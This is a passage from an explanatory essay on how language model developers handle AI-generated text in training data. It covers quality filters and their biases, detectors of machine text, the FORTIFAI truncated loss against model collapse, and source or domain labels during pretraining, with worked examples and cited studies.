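There is little evidence on whether filters do this. In the nearest test, *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared human YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019 with comments that 35 language models wrote about the same videos. They joined comments into documents of 256 to 512 tokens and ran them through the usual filters for duplicates, readability, perplexity and repeated meaning. The filters kept the most text from the human comments and from comments by a mixture of models that each had a different aspect of the video to discuss. They removed more of the text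 from comments by a single model.

In this test, the filters did not favour model text in general, probably because several penalise repetition. Scores for educational value were similar for all groups. But few YouTube comments are explanatory, so the test can't show how a classifier like DCLM's would score a chatbot's article on photosynthesis compared with a person's.

Quality filters also affect whose writing a model learns from. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) ran American high school newspapers through a copy of the filter used for GPT-3. Newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. The filter had been trained on books, Wikipedia and popular web pages as examples of good writing, so it gave similar writing higher scores. Text in a dialect that people seldom use in formal writing is especially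 likely to be filtered out.

### Finding and removing model text

A developer who doesn't want a model to imitate earlier models can try to delete their text from the training data. Suppose AI wrote 100,000 of a million pages, and a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the human pages and misses a fifth of the AI pages, with most of the missed pages being edited drafts. Deleting the flagged pages removes 9,000 human pages and leaves 891,000 human pages and 20,000 AI pages, so the AI share falls from 10 to 2.2 percent.

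Deleting text that detectors flag as AI-written is worth the loss of some human writing if the false alarms are spread evenly, but often they aren't. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang and colleagues, 2023) found that seven detectors of the time wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written. Detectors have improved greatly since then, but a detector with a low overall error rate can still have a high one for a small group. Deletion also leaves behind the AI text that detectors are worst at recognising.

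*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) assesses whole collections of text instead of single pages. The program measures vocabulary variety, how quickly the frequency of rare phrases drops off, and how much a text's perplexity differs between three small language models. It then calculates how far the collection is from human text written before chatbots. Myakala and colleagues also tested the program on legal, clinical and code collections, which are naturally repetitive and so easy to mistake for AI text.

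With a simple threshold, the program raised four times as many false alarms as intended, which at a 5 percent target would mean rejecting one clean collection in five. A more careful calibration brought the rate close to the target. The researchers then checked whether removing AI text improved a model trained on the collection. At their small scale, the AI text had done no measurable harm, so there was no lost performance to recover, and removing more text than was AI-written risked making the model worse.

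Detectors of this kind also target only one type of machine source. Most of Lsjbot's articles and the older translations from Google Translate don't read like a chatbot's prose, so a detector trained on chatbots may miss them. Even a perfect detector would delete a correct, tested program along with a useless advertisement if a model wrote both.

### Ignoring what the model already expects

A developer can also leave the text alone and change the training loss. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) observe in *FORTIFAI* that a model assigns higher probabilities to its own writing than to text it hasn't seen. They therefore keep the usual loss for tokens to which the model gives a probability of at most γ, and set it to zero for the rest. With γ at 0.9, the model stops learning from tokens it already predicts with a probability above 90%.

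For a bell curve, this means ignoring the numbers near the mean. Training only on numbers at least a standard deviations away multiplies the variance by

1 + a × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a))

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ is the share of it below a. If each generation's sampling habits keep only 90 percent of the variance, ignoring the tenth of the numbers closest to the mean restores it. Ignoring many more makes the variance grow every round, and a simulation in *FORTIFAI* shows that a threshold set too low can have that effect.

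The main experiments used small Llama and Gemma models over six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier text and the researchers added a new portion of human text, so the human share fell from 100 percent to about a sixth. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues report that models with the new loss could tolerate more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they began to collapse, defined as test scores falling below a set level.

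The new loss delays the decline by training the model toward slightly different probabilities. Suppose that "draw" follows a phrase 95 percent of the time. Once the model's probability for "draw" passes 0.9, examples where it does follow no longer change the model, while the other 5 percent still push the probability down. The probability therefore settles near 90 percent, and the model writes the rarer words twice as often as people do. This offsets the effect of a low temperature. If the generated text already had the right proportions, the same adjustment would introduce an error.

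The method also can't distinguish machine text from predictable human text, because a model assigns equally high probability to the middle of a cookie notice or a well-known quotation. A false statement in generated text still affects training if the model assigns it low probability.

### Labels instead of filters

Filters and modified losses determine how much a model learns from a text. A label instead identifies the text's source, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the words. When each document starts with a label, training pushes the model towards p(x | label), a separate distribution for each source.

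If every post in the forum where a bot writes 2 percent of the posts begins with "person" or "bot", the model learns to produce the bot's phrase and link only after "bot". A developer who then starts each prompt with "person" rarely gets either. But the same parameters process both kinds of post, so what the model learns from the bot's posts about things such as product names can still help it elsewhere. Deleting those posts would have removed that information along with the phrase and link.

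Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in the part of *Physics of Language Models* on knowledge capacity, showed that labels can also protect what a model learns from good text. They trained models on artificial biographies and measured how many bits of information about the people each model had stored. In one test, useful biographies that appeared 100 times during training made up an eighth of the training text, and junk made up the rest. The junk reduced the useful knowledge stored by a factor of 20. When the researchers put a marker in front of every useful biography, as if adding "wikipedia.org" to a Wikipedia page, the reduction shrank to a factor of 2. The model could learn from the training text alone that the marker indicated quality, because the facts after it recurred and memorising them lowered the training loss.

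Labelling text with its web address also helps when models train on real websites, which are less tidy. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90 percent of training. They left the names out for the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens performed as well on standard tasks as one trained normally on 240 billion.

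Users also had some control over the output because they could start a prompt with an address. Starting with "wikipedia.org" made harmful output less likely. An invented address, "factquizmaster.com", improved answers to general knowledge questions, so the model had learned something about what addresses mean in addition to a list of sites.

A label can mark quality as well as origin. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak and colleagues (2023) used an automatic score to mark training text as good or bad, then prompted the model with the "good" marker. The model still learned from the bad text, but its undesirable output fell by up to a factor of ten, and it did about as well on other tasks as a model trained normally.

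If a prompt has no label, the model relies on what it learned from unlabelled text. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the last tenth of the training text was unlabelled but came from the same mixture of sites as the rest, so the model learned to imitate that mixture by default. A developer who wants a different default has to choose the unlabelled text carefully or add the right label to every prompt.

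Labels also have to be available and reasonably accurate. A domain name identifies Wikipedia, but it doesn't show which articles a bot wrote, and many news sites publish human and AI text under the same domain. Developers could use a detector's score as a label instead of deleting the flagged pages. Wrongly flagging a person's writing would then do less harm, because the model would still learn from the page, though it might come to associate a non-native writer's style with machines.

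Cebuano Wikipedia's edit history shows which articles Lsjbot created, so developers could easily label them accurately. The labels could keep the bot's templates out of a model's ordinary writing, but the model would have to learn ordinary Cebuano from the fewer than 1 percent of articles that the bot did not create, plus whatever other Cebuano text the developers could find.
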